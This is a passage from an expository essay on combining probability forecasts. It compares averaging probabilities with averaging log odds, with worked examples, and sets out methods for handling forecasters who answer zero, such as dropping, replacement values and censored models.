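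Their corrected bound was less than one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the old one. A flaw in a safety argument therefore doesn't make the disaster likely. The hardest number to defend in the formula is the probability of disaster if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what that is for the Large Hadron Collider. They show convincingly that the overall probability of disaster should be above zero, but much less clearly how far above.

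Critics have also worried that the argument proves too much, because nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, with no plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the possibility gives no reason to act differently. This reply is about decisions, and a forecaster could still give both possibilities some minute probability. Very small probabilities are also sometimes justified. People run lotteries successfully because they can calculate chances well below one in a million from a mechanism they understand and have tested many times.

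The argument applies more strongly to informal reasoning, which most forecasters rely on. Suppose one of the two people at zero on the example panel has an argument that the event cannot happen. She is 95% confident in the argument, and without it she would put the event at 2%. Her probability should then be 5% of 2%, or 0.1%, the same answer two other panelists gave. The XPT participant who thought that only God could end the world is in a similar position. By his own account, the probability is zero only if God never decides to end the world, and he could also be wrong about the theology.

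### How often "impossible" things happen

People who call something impossible are wrong often enough for this to matter in practice. The best-known evidence is in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), for which the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed the predictions of 284 experts in politics, economics and related fields for almost twenty years. According to Leonard Mlodinow's review of a later book, Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), about 15% of the events that the experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the "sure things" did not.

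The experts' coarse scale explains part of this. According to Collins in *Expert Political Judgment*, they rated three possible outcomes of each question from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. In whole numbers, the lowest rating above zero is 1, or 10%, so an expert who thought an outcome had a 3% chance would have written 0. But if every zero stood for a probability below 5%, fewer than 5% of those events should have happened. Rounding can't explain why 15% did, unless "little or no chance" also included some ratings of 1.

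The 15% also does not apply to every zero. Tetlock asked questions such as whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same, where each answer was plausible. A zero for human extinction by 2100 is a different kind of judgment. *Long range subjective probability*, which Tetlock co-wrote, also complains that reviewers eager to expose bad experts often exaggerated how poorly those experts had done.

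Some experts answered zero more often than others. Gardner and Tetlock, in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), divide experts into "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who drew on many sources and often changed direction mid-argument. The hedgehogs were far more likely to call things certain or impossible, and they were less accurate. However, most of the zeros in the XPT came from superforecasters, so a zero doesn't show that a forecaster is poor.

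Psychologists have found the same overconfidence on questions that don't involve prediction. In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and how sure they were of their answers. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, people who said they were 100% sure were right only 70% to 85% of the time. When a question has two possible answers, being 100% sure of one means giving the other a probability of zero, so the answers given zero were correct 15% to 30% of the time.

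Fischhoff and his colleagues wondered whether people had misunderstood probabilities, so they ran a second experiment with odds, which let people express extreme confidence more finely. Participants saw pairs of causes of death, such as leukemia and drowning, chose the more common one and stated the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. Even when they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1, they were right only 85% to 90% of the time, when they should have made at most one mistake in 10,000 answers.

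### How small should the number be?

The participants who gave odds of a million to one obeyed Cromwell's rule, since they left some room for error, but they left far too little. The rule excludes only zero, so a forecaster who follows it still has to choose between probabilities such as one in a hundred, one in a million and one in a trillion.

Statisticians face a simpler version of this choice when an event has never occurred in their data. In an example from *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002), none of the first 167 patients given a new contrast agent, a substance that patients receive before a medical scan, has had a serious reaction. The best-fitting estimate of the risk is zero, but few doctors would tell the next patient that a reaction is impossible. The "rule of three" instead gives an upper limit on the risk, 3 divided by the number of patients, which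 is 1.8% here. If the true risk were that high, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients.

The upper limit is a poor best guess, however, and Bayesian estimates fall between it and zero. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary patient with a reaction and one without, for an estimate of 1 in 169, or 0.6%. But doctors also know that the old agent caused such reactions in 1.5 of every 1,000 patients, and the new one is presumably similar. A doctor who gives that knowledge as much weight as data from 1,000 patients on the new agent would estimate 1.5 in 1,167, or 0.13%. The data from the 167 patients are compatible with all of these figures, and the two estimates differ because they put different weight on experience with the old agent.

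Forecasters of unprecedented events either have no comparable past case or disagree about which one is relevant. Someone who sees a new technology as one more in a long series of inventions that didn't kill everyone will start from a much lower probability than someone who compares it to the arrival of a more capable species. Both can follow Cromwell's rule, one at 10% and the other at one in a billion, and still be more than 18 units apart in log odds.

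## What happens when you average probabilities, and when you average log odds?

If one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it one in a billion, averaging their probabilities (the linear pool) gives 5%, while averaging their log odds (the logarithmic pool) gives about one in 95,000. These are by far the two most studied pooling rules, according to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*. Each gives sensible results under some assumptions about where the forecasts came from and poor results under others.

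### The formulas

Suppose n people answer p₁ to pₙ, and the analyst gives them weights w₁ to wₙ, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. The linear pool is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

For the logarithmic pool, the analyst converts each answer to log odds, L = ln(p/(1 − p)), and averages those instead:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ.

She then turns the result back into a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)). She could also get the pooled odds by raising each person's odds to the power of their weight and multiplying the results. If she gives a weight of three quarters to a forecaster at 10% and one quarter to a forecaster at 1%, the linear pool is 7.75% and the logarithmic pool is 5.75%.

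Both rules extend to questions with more than two outcomes. The linear pool averages the experts' probabilities for each outcome separately. The logarithmic pool takes the weighted geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

### How much one person can change the result

On a panel of n people with equal weights, raising one answer from zero to a small probability e raises the linear pool by only e/n. If one of the two people at zero on the example panel answered 0.01% instead, the mean would rise from 11.121% to 11.122%. The person at 50% contributes five percentage points to the mean.

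In the logarithmic pool, if one person out of ten lowers an answer from 1% to one in a trillion, the pooled odds fall by a factor of ten. An answer of exactly zero makes the pooled probability zero, which is called the veto. A small weight doesn't prevent it, because a thousandth of minus infinity is still minus infinity. The analyst has to remove the person or replace the zero with a positive number.

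*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists among the linear pool's disadvantages that no single agent can veto an undesirable outcome. This objection is reasonable if the group's members are deciding what should happen, but weaker if they are forecasting, because a war doesn't become less likely when one forecaster rules it out.

An answer of 100% forces the logarithmic pool to 100%, just as an answer of 0% forces it to 0%, so the pool is undefined for a panel with both. Defining it as 50% would be arbitrary, because a pair of answers very close to 0% and 100% can pool to any probability, depending on how close each one is.

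| Low answer | High answer | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million short of certainty | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million short of certainty | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion short of certainty | 50% | 99.9% |

Rounding these answers would give 0% and 100% in every row. The logarithmic pool depends on which of the two forecasters is closer to certainty, and rounding removes that information.

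With three or more outcomes, vetoes can conflict even if nobody answers 100%. Suppose three experts forecast a race between three horses, and each gives a different horse a probability of zero. Every horse has a geometric mean of zero, and rescaling can't make three zeros add up to 1. The linear pool still works, and it gives an outcome zero only if every expert with a positive weight does.

### Five people at 0.1% and five at 30%

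The two rules can also disagree widely when nobody answers zero. Suppose five people answer 0.1% and five answer 30%. Averaging the probabilities gives 15.05%, while averaging the log odds gives about 2.0%. The table shows how these results change if one camp changes its answer.

| Low camp | High camp | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% | 15.05% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 30.05% | 3.7% |
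| 0.0001% | 30% | 15.00% | 0.065% |
| 0% | 30% | 15% | 0% |

The linear pool is almost exactly half the high camp's answer in every row. It is suitable when the camps rely on rival theories, one of which is right, and the analyst has no idea which. She then gives a 50% chance to a probability of 0.1% and a 50% chance to a probability of 30%, which averages to 15.05%. Nobody on the panel believes that number, and the analyst would abandon it as soon as she learned which theory was right.

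The logarithmic pool is suitable when forecasters all try to interpret the same evidence and make random errors, with their odds as likely to be too high by some factor as too low by the same factor. Its odds of about 1 to 48 are 21 times the low camp's and one twenty-first of the high camp's. Random errors of this kind cancel out when you average log odds but not when you average probabilities. For example, if the correct answer is 1%, forecasters whose odds are ten times too high answer about 9.2%, and those whose odds are ten times too low answer about 0.1%. With half the forecasters in each group, the logarithmic pool gives 1%, but the linear pool gives 4.6%.

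However, independent random errors would usually put many people near the middle. Two tight clusters with nothing in between look more like a disagreement between theories, which favors the linear reading. But that reading also requires the theories to be equally plausible, and the number of people who hold a theory is poor evidence of its plausibility. If nine people said 0.1% and one said 30%, the linear pool would be 3.1% and the logarithmic pool 0.18%. The organizers chose the even split in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, so an equally weighted pool of either kind would partly reflect that choice.

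### Splitting a question into parts

Many researchers compare pooling rules by listing properties that a good rule should have and proving which rules have them. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) discusses two such properties. If everyone holds the same opinions, the pool should match them, and the pooled probability of an event should depend only on the probabilities people assign to that event. János Aczél and Carl Wagner (1980) and Kevin McConway (1981) proved that when there are more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools have both properties.

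McConway also showed that the second property is equivalent to marginalization, which means that adding or removing other survey questions doesn't change an event's pooled probability. For example, the analyst gets the same probability of rain whether she pools forecasts for rain alone or pools forecasts for light rain, heavy rain and no rain and then adds the results for light and heavy rain.

The theorem doesn't help with a single yes/no question, because the logarithmic pool also has both properties in that case. The difference appears when an event can happen in more than one way. For example, a disaster could be caused by A or B, but not both.

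| | Cause A | Cause B | Disaster from either cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| Second forecaster | 0.1% | 10% | 10.1% |
| Linear pool | 5.05% | 5.05% | 10.1% |
| Logarithmic pool of the three outcomes | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.2% |

Both forecasters put the total risk at 10.1%. The logarithmic pool also gives 10.1% if the analyst pools only their totals, but it gives 2.2% if she pools their forecasts for each cause and adds up the results. If each forecaster had answered zero for the other's cause, the second method would have given 0%, even though both would have put the total at 10%.

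This can be the right result, though it looks like a serious defect. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) gives a similar example with three outcomes. One expert gives the first outcome 0.04% and splits the rest equally, and the other expert does the same with the second outcome. If each has found strong evidence against one outcome, the third should be very likely. The logarithmic pool gives it 94.6%, while the linear pool gives it 50%. In the disaster example, 2.2% is therefore reasonable if the forecasters have good evidence against each other's causes, but 10.1% is much more sensible if each is a specialist who has hardly thought about the other cause.

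*Average probabilities, not log odds* uses marginalization as its main argument. In its example, exactly one of three events A, B and C must occur, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. If the analyst takes the logarithmic pool for each event separately, she gets 32.5% for each, which adds up to 97.5%. The linear pool gives one third each. A reader replied that the analyst can rescale the three numbers to total 100%. The essay's author answered that the probability of A would then rise from 32.5% to 33.3% just because someone had also asked about B and C. The analyst could predict this rise before hearing the experts' views on B and C, so those views can't be the reason for it.

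Dietrich and List question whether each event's pooled probability should depend only on opinions about that event. A linear pool has to give each person the same weight on every event, since otherwise the results may not add up. An analyst therefore can't give a virologist more weight on pandemics and an economist more weight on recessions within one linear pool. There also seems to be no reason why the pooled probability of a composite event such as "snow or wind" should depend only on people's probabilities for that combination, and not on what they think about snow and wind separately.

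### Updating on new evidence

The logarithmic pool has a different advantage, called external Bayesianity. If everyone learns the same fact and agrees on how strongly it supports the event, the analyst gets the same result whether the experts update their forecasts before she pools them or she pools the old forecasts and then updates the result.

Suppose the two-camp panel sees a warning sign that is ten times as probable if the event is going to happen as it is if not. The low camp moves from 0.1% to 1.0%, and the high camp moves from 30% to 81%. The logarithmic pool is 17% whether the experts update before the analyst pools their forecasts or the analyst pools first and then updates. The linear pool is 41% in the first case and 64% in the second.

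Christian Genest proved in 1984 that external Bayesianity leads to the logarithmic pool, but the result needs a further condition. Pennock and Wellman (1999), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, report that any externally Bayesian rule that respects unanimity is a logarithmic pool, although *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* notes that other rules qualify too. Roche (2019), in *Composite Bayesian inference*, excludes those other rules by requiring that the pooled probability of an outcome depend only on people's probabilities for that same outcome. Only logarithmic pools whose weights add up to 1 meet this condition as well.

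Supporters of the linear pool reply that the discrepancy between 41% and 64% comes from keeping the weights fixed. The warning sign is also evidence about the camps, because the high camp expected it more. Suppose the sign had a 50% chance of appearing if the event was coming and a 5% chance if not. The low camp would have given the sign a probability of 5.0% and the high camp 18.5%. If the camps started with equal weights, Bayes' theorem now gives the low camp a weight of 21% and the high camp 79%. With these new weights, the linear pool of the updated forecasts is 64%, the same as pooling first and then updating.

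This is a good reply if the analyst thinks that one camp has the right theory. The logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian only if its weights stay fixed as evidence arrives, so an analyst who uses it this way learns nothing about who has been predicting well.

The choice of time period raises a similar problem. Suppose one expert thinks an institution has a 1% chance of collapsing each year and another says 0.01%. Over a century, these rates imply probabilities of 63% and 1%. Averaging the annual probabilities gives 0.505% per year, or 40% over the century, while averaging the century probabilities gives 32%. If one of the experts is right, 32% is correct, because every year without a collapse makes the lower estimate more credible and a fixed annual rate ignores that. The logarithmic pool also depends on the time period, giving a century probability of 9.6% when applied to the annual probabilities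 and 11.7% when applied to the century ones.

### No rule has every attractive property

According to Pennock and Wellman, Genest showed that the only rule that respects unanimity and satisfies both marginalization and external Bayesianity is to choose one expert and ignore the rest.

Many people would also like a rule to preserve independence. In Pennock and Wellman's example, two people forecast two events that both consider independent. One gives each event 50%, and the other gives them 80% and 60%. The linear pool gives the events 65% and 55%, so if they were independent, both would happen with probability 35.75%. The pool gives 36.5% instead, so each event becomes slight evidence for the other. The logarithmic pool keeps these two events independent, but it can fail to preserve independence when there are more events.

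The linear pool's result makes sense if one of the two people is right. If the first event happens, the person who gave it 80% becomes more credible, and that person also gave the second event a higher probability. Dietrich and List argue that a rule need not always preserve independence, since people may agree by accident that two events are unrelated, with no insight into their causes.

Because the properties conflict, the choice of rule depends on the purpose. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, conclude that no single strategy works on every occasion. They also discuss pooling opinions into a range, such as 20% to 40%, which avoids some of the choices but doesn't give a single number. Dietrich and List think the linear pool is justified as a fair way to represent a group's opinions, but not as a way to find the truth. To find the truth, they recommend geometric averaging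 when people share the same information, and multiplying probabilities when each person has private information. Their verdict on the linear pool seems too strong, because the laws of probability require averaging the probabilities when exactly one theory is right and nobody knows which.

### How scoring rules lead to pooling rules

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* connects the choice of pool to the choice of score. Suppose an analyst's forecast will be scored, and she knows nothing about the question except the experts' answers. She could pick an expert at random and copy the answer. The forecast that guarantees the largest improvement over this strategy, whatever happens, is the linear pool under the Brier score and the logarithmic pool under the log score.

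The table shows the penalties for the two-camp panel. "Random expert" is the average penalty from copying one of the ten people at random.

| | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, random expert | 0.744 | 0.045 |
| Brier score, linear pool (15.05%) | 0.722 | 0.023 |
| Log score, random expert | 4.056 | 0.179 |
| Log score, logarithmic pool (2.0%) | 3.898 | 0.021 |

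Compared with picking an expert at random, the linear pool reduces the Brier penalty by 0.022 and the logarithmic pool reduces the log penalty by 0.158, whether or not the event happens. Any other forecast would do better in one case but worse in the other. For example, if the event happens, the logarithmic pool's Brier penalty is 0.960, much worse than a random expert's.

The link comes from the difference between a forecaster's penalties for the two outcomes. This difference changes in proportion to the forecast probability under the Brier score and to the log odds under the log score. The analyst averages the difference across the experts and finds the forecast that corresponds to the average. The same procedure works for many other scores and gives a pooling rule for each.

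An analyst who cares about the difference between 1% and 0.1% therefore has a reason to use the log score and the logarithmic pool, and one who sees them as nearly the same has a reason to use the Brier score and the linear pool. But the guarantee only compares the pool with copying a random expert. It doesn't establish which rule will be more accurate on real questions, and one rule could be better under both scores. The guarantee also fails for zeros under the log score, because if one expert answers zero and the event happens, the logarithmic pool's penalty and the expected penalty from copying a random expert are both infinite.

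### A market of bettors

The price in a prediction market can equal the linear pool without anyone calculating it. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies traders who follow the Kelly criterion, betting to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth. They buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if the event happens. A trader whose probability p is above the market price m bets a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on the event. A trader whose probability is below the price bets a fraction (m − p)/m against it.

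The bets on the two sides balance when the price equals the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. If everyone is equally rich, this is the plain average. *Condorcet Markets* (2023) restates this known result. If each member of the example panel had $100, the price would be 11.1 cents. The two panelists who answered zero would bet everything against the event, because they would see no risk. The table shows how much money some panelists would have afterwards.

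| Forecast | Wealth if the event happens | Wealth if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $112.51 |
| 0.1% | $0.90 | $112.40 |
| 1% | $8.99 | $111.39 |
| 10% | $89.92 | $101.26 |
| 50% | $449.60 | $56.26 |

Someone who answers zero therefore influences the price of this contract, but if the event happens, they lose all their money and can't influence any later price, which is the market's version of Cromwell's rule. The person at 0.1% keeps 90 cents and could recover in time.

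The changes in wealth also follow Bayes' theorem. If we treat a trader's share of total wealth before the event as the prior probability that the trader is right, their share afterward is the updated probability. The market price can therefore become more accurate even if no trader changes their beliefs. In one simulation, Beygelzimer and colleagues gave 100 traders equal wealth and random beliefs that never changed. The price still closely followed the observed frequency of the event, because money moved to the traders who had been more accurate.

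Over any series of questions, the market's total log penalty exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the wealth. With ten traders who start with equal wealth, the limit is 2.3, even if some of the others answer zero to events that happen. In a logarithmic pool with fixed weights, a single mistaken zero makes the total penalty infinite.

However, the argument depends on repetition. A unique event has no earlier rounds to learn from, so the price depends on how much money people happen to start with. The argument also requires traders to ignore what they could infer from the price about other people's information. Many real bettors use fractional Kelly, betting only a fixed fraction of the recommended amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to averaging one's own probability with the market price. Someone who claims the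 probability is zero but bets half the recommended amount bets as if the probability were half the market price.

The linear pool also suits many decisions. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million. Without the precaution, the expected loss is $20,000 if the low camp is right and $6 million if the high camp is right. An analyst who thinks the camps are equally likely to be right should expect a loss of about $3 million and pay for the precaution. With the logarithmic pool of 2.0%, she would expect a loss of only about $400,000 and would not pay. *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes the more general point that when the stakes are high, the possibility that the higher estimate is right usually matters more than the exact size of the lower one.

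### Averaging calibrated forecasts

*Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) shows that if two or more different forecasts are each well calibrated, any linear pool (a weighted average of the probabilities) that gives weight to more than one of them is not well calibrated.

Suppose an event happens exactly when two fair coins both land heads. Carl sees the first coin and Dina sees the second. Each answers 50% after seeing heads and 0% after seeing tails. Each is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens half the time when that person answers 50% and never when that person answers 0%.

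| Coins | Answers | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Does the event happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| One heads, one tails | 50% and 0% | 25% | 0% | No |
| Both tails | 0% and 0% | 0% | 0% | No |

In the coin example, the event never happens when the linear pool gives it 25% and always happens when the pool gives it 50%. The pool is underconfident, meaning its forecasts are too close to the base rate, which is 25% here. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) proves this for averages of calibrated forecasts in general. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that the pool's underconfidence is twice the average disagreement among the forecasters. In the example, anyone who took the linear pool at face value would expect an average Brier penalty of 0.156, but the actual average is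 0.094. The difference of 0.0625 is twice the average squared distance between the forecasts and their mean.

In this example, the logarithmic pool is right to give zero whenever someone answers zero, because that person has seen a coin that rules the event out. But when both coins land heads, it gives only 50%, even though the two people's information together makes the event certain. Neither kind of average can exceed the highest answer.

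Real forecasters are seldom so well calibrated. If they are overconfident, averaging their probabilities can help because it moves the result away from the extremes. *Forecast combinations* cites 2004 work by Stephen Hora that found this in theory and in data. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, offer this as a partial explanation for the linear pool's long success. They prove that a linear pool can't be the ideal way to combine ideal forecasts, but add that this matters less in practice because forecasts are hardly ever ideal.

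### Does a low answer mean strong evidence?

The main argument for averaging log odds is that they measure evidence. Neyman and Roughgarden consider one expert at 0.1% and another at 50%. If both started from even odds and are calibrated, the first has seen evidence of 999 to 1 against the event and the second has seen nothing informative. Averaging their probabilities gives about 25%, which makes little use of the first expert's evidence. Averaging their log odds gives about 3%, the forecast of an imaginary expert who has seen the average amount of evidence. Averaging evidence makes most sense if the experts' evidence overlaps. If their evidence is entirely separate, the analyst should add it together, and Roche notes that weights summing to 1 therefore tend to produce cautious forecasts.

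All this assumes that the experts are calibrated. Neyman and Roughgarden show that without calibration, an analyst learning the best weights for a logarithmic pool can suffer a loss she never recovers from when one expert gives a tiny probability to something that happens. Their method still works if the experts are only roughly calibrated, as long as nobody understates a probability by more than some fixed factor. A zero for an event that can happen breaks this condition, because it understates the probability by an infinite factor. Events that experts call impossible do sometimes happen, so the logarithmic pool gives unlimited influence to answers that are often unreliable. One careless zero should therefore not decide the result, and few supporters of the rule think it should.

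*Average probabilities, not log odds* also questions whether low answers reflect strong evidence, since a tiny probability may only be the starting point for a very specific event. Suppose two experts forecast the exact sequence of 20 coin tosses. One gives every sequence the same probability, about one in a million, which only assumes that the coin is fair. The other gives 10% to one particular sequence, which requires remarkable evidence even though it is closer to 50%. For that sequence, the linear pool is 5% and the logarithmic pool is about 0.03%.

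Readers found counterexamples to the essay's further claim that averaging log odds is never reasonable. One reader simulated a probability that starts at 50% and changes as news arrives. Each expert looks at it once, at a random moment, and reports its value. The experts are all calibrated, but those who look later know more, and nobody knows who they are. More extreme answers tend to come from later looks, so they should get more weight. Averaging log odds did better than averaging probabilities across a wide range of simulation settings. The essay's author first objected that the experts were overconfident but withdrew the objection after the reader explained the model.

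Another reader suggested that forecasters make random errors in log odds, as described earlier. The author replied that with only one forecaster, the logarithmic pool wrongly copies the answer without correcting for the error. The reader accepted this but noted that with many forecasters the average log odds would approach the right answer, while the average probability might not. Others argued that the question is empirical, and that the median and the average of log odds had beaten the mean probability in the forecasts they cared about.

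Readers also raised a hard case for the linear pool. Nine people say that the chance of winning a lottery with random numbers is one in 100 million, and a tenth says one in 10. The linear pool is about 1%, which would make the ticket look like an excellent purchase, while the logarithmic pool is about one in 20 million. But someone replied that the same ten answers could come from asking whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people calculate from the length of the sequence that a match is extremely unlikely, while the tenth looks the sequence up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. An analyst who sees only the ten numbers can't tell whether the tenth person is badly wrong, as in the lottery, or the only one worth listening to, as with the virus.

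## What can an analyst do with the zeros?

An analyst who doesn't want a single zero to decide the result has to handle the zeros before averaging log odds. On the example panel, common treatments give logarithmic pools ranging from 0.016% to 1.79%, more than a hundredfold difference, even though the other eight answers stay the same.

### Dropping them

The simplest treatment is to ignore the two zeros and pool the other eight answers, which gives 1.79%. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, ignored the zeros in the XPT's forecasts because he thought nobody could be infinitely confident that humans will not go extinct. He supposed that the people who answered zero meant the risk was astronomically low.

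If the analyst is right about what the forecasters who answered zero meant, dropping their answers makes the result too high. Leaving a person out of an average has the same effect as replacing their answer with the average of everyone else's. Dropping the two zeros therefore treats them as answers of 1.79%, which is higher than four of the eight positive answers. It biases the other pooling rules upward too. Without the zeros, the panel's mean rises from 11.1% to 13.9% and its median from 0.55% to 5.5%.

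Dropping zeros also makes the pool jump up when it should fall. If both people had answered one in a trillion, the logarithmic pool would be 0.016%. If they then lowered their answers to zero, the analyst would drop those answers and the pool would rise to 1.79%.

How zeros are treated matters in real data too. Grilo converted the XPT's forecasts to annual risks. For extinction by nuclear weapons, he excluded ten zeros out of 161 forecasts and got a logarithmic pool of about 9.4 in a million per year. Replacing the zeros with the lowest positive forecast would have given about 2.6 in a million, but would hardly have changed the mean.

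Deleting zeros also distorts comparisons between groups if one group has more zeros than the other. *Methods for Data Below the Reporting Limit*, a chapter of a textbook on water statistics, calls deletion the worst way to handle measurements that are too low to report. In its example, 70% of one group's values and 23% of the other's are below the limit, so deleting them would compare the top 30% of one group with the top 77% of the other. In the XPT, most of the zeros came from superforecasters, so dropping them makes the superforecasters look less different from the specialists than they were.

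Dropping a zero is reasonable if the expert was rejecting the question, as long as experts who reject it would not have answered much higher or lower than the rest.

### Replacing them with a fixed number

Many analysts instead replace each zero with a small positive probability. The table shows the example panel's logarithmic pool for four replacement values.

| Replacement value | Logarithmic pool |
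|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.39% |
| 0.01% | 0.64% |
| 1 in a million | 0.26% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.016% |

A short formula explains the pattern. Let s be the share of answers that are zero, G the geometric mean of the odds of the positive answers, and r the odds of the replacement value. The mean log odds are (1 − s) ln G + s ln r, so

pooled odds = G^(1 − s) × r^s.

Dividing r by ten multiplies the pooled odds by 10^(−s). (Dividing a small probability by ten also divides its odds by about ten.) A fifth of the example panel answered zero, so each tenfold cut multiplies the pooled odds by 10^(−0.2), or 0.63. Lowering r from 0.01% to one in a million takes two such cuts, which multiply the pooled odds by 0.40 and lower the pooled probability from 0.64% to 0.26%.

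| Share of zeros | Effect of each tenfold cut on the pooled odds | Tenfold cuts needed to divide the pooled odds by ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | multiplied by 0.89 | 20 |
| 20% | multiplied by 0.63 | 5 |
| 50% | multiplied by 0.32 | 2 |

The pooled odds keep falling as the replacement value shrinks, so the choice of value matters however small it is. A tenfold error in the value does little harm if only a few experts answer zero, but if half the panel does, the value influences the result as much as all the positive answers combined.

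A replacement value can also be too high. If 0.5% replaces the zeros, the two people who answered zero count as more worried than the three who answered 0.01%, 0.1% and 0.1%. The value should be no higher than the lowest positive answer, unless the analyst has evidence that the zeros were careless.

Some analysts put a floor under the pooled forecast instead of the individual answers. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) averages forecasts from AI models, then raises any average below 5% to 5% and lowers any above 95% to 95%, so that the log score stays finite. This does little harm on questions such as whether Discord will announce plans to go public by a certain date, but it would be useless for rare events. On the example panel, it would raise a logarithmic pool of 0% to 5%, whatever the other eight people had said. A 5% floor under each answer would be no better, because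 it would raise six of the ten answers to 5% and give a pool of 9.9%.

### Borrowing a number from the rest of the panel

The analyst can also base the replacement value on the other answers. One tool for this is aggutils, the Forecasting Research Institute's R package of pooling rules. Before averaging log odds, it replaces zeros with a low percentile of the non-zero answers, by default the 5th (Hickman and Jacobs, 2023, *Utilities for Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts*). It treats answers of 100% symmetrically. The package's trimmed means, which need no logarithms, do not replace zeros.

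The example panel has eight positive answers. Their 5th percentile lies 35% of the way from the lowest, 0.01%, to the next, 0.1%, so the replacement value is 0.0415%. Using it gives a logarithmic pool of 0.85%.

This method is automatic and adapts to the question. If everyone else's answers are between 10% and 40%, a zero is replaced with something near 10%, and if they are all below one in a million, the replacement is too. But the method assumes that the people who answered zero hold about the same opinion as those who gave the lowest positive answers. Because the replacement is a percentile of the positive answers, it can't be lower than the lowest of them. Here it gives the two people who answered zero a probability four times that of the person who answered 0.01%.

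It can also raise the pool when someone becomes less worried. Suppose the person at 0.01% switches to zero. The lowest positive answers are now the two at 0.1%, so the 5th percentile is 0.1%, and all three zeros take that value. The pool rises from 0.85% to 1.27%.

### Tying the number to a detection limit

Chemists and geologists have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Compositional data describe the parts of a whole, such as the share of each mineral in a rock. Statisticians usually analyze these data by taking logarithms of the ratios between parts, and a zero makes those logarithms infinite. A yes/no forecast is a composition with two parts, p and 1 − p, and its log odds are the logarithm of their ratio.

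Specialists in this field distinguish rounded zeros, which stand for amounts too small to detect, from true zeros. Replacing a rounded zero with a small number makes sense. But if a household of teetotalers spends nothing on alcohol, the zero is true, and replacing it with a small positive number would be an error. Similarly, a forecaster who answers zero may have rounded down a small probability or may think the event is impossible.

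For rounded zeros, the replacement value depends on the detection limit. The software in Palarea-Albaladejo and Martin-Fernandez, *Treatment of Zeros, Left-Censored and Missing Values in Compositional Data Sets*, lets the user enter a separate limit for each component or each sample. For the simplest kind of replacement, the suggested value is 65% of the limit, with the other parts scaled down to keep the total the same. If the example panel's form accepted no positive answer below 0.01%, each zero would become 0.0065%, and the logarithmic pool would be 0.59%. Unlike a percentile of the other answers, this value is always below every positive answer.

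The 65% figure is still a convention, and water scientists have become wary of such conventions. *Methods for Data Below the Reporting Limit* describes a factory whose wastewater often contains too little copper to measure. Its daily average is legal if the factory counts those samples as zero, but illegal if the regulator counts them as equal to the reporting limit. In another example, a standard test finds a significant difference between two groups of samples when the unmeasured values count as zero, but not when they count as the reporting limit. Helsel (2006) concludes in *Fabricating data* that scientists should rarely substitute values in this way.

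Alternatively, an analyst can calculate a range. *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (2020) treats a rounded survey answer as an unknown number between two bounds. If each of the panel's two zeros could stand for anything from 0% to 0.01%, the linear pool hardly changes, but the logarithmic pool could be anywhere from 0% to 0.64%. Calculating this range doesn't require guessing where the two forecasts lie between those bounds, and it shows that we can learn little about the logarithmic pool from the zeros beyond an upper bound.

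The limit may also be uncertain, because a forecaster who rounds has a personal limit above the form's. An analyst who can estimate these personal limits from the forecasters' other answers can use a different limit for each person.

### Censored models

To get a single number without choosing a replacement value, the analyst can fit a statistical model to all the panel's answers, including the zeros. The model treats each zero as an answer somewhere below the limit, for example below 0.01%.

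1. Assume that the log odds of people like those on the panel follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with an unknown mean and standard deviation.
2. For a trial mean and standard deviation, calculate the height of the curve at each of the eight positive answers.
3. For each of the two zeros, calculate the area under the curve below the limit, which has log odds of −9.21. This is the probability that a person's answer would be too low to report.
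4. Multiply the ten numbers together, and look for the mean and standard deviation that make the product as large as possible. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood.
5. Turn the best-fitting mean back into a probability.

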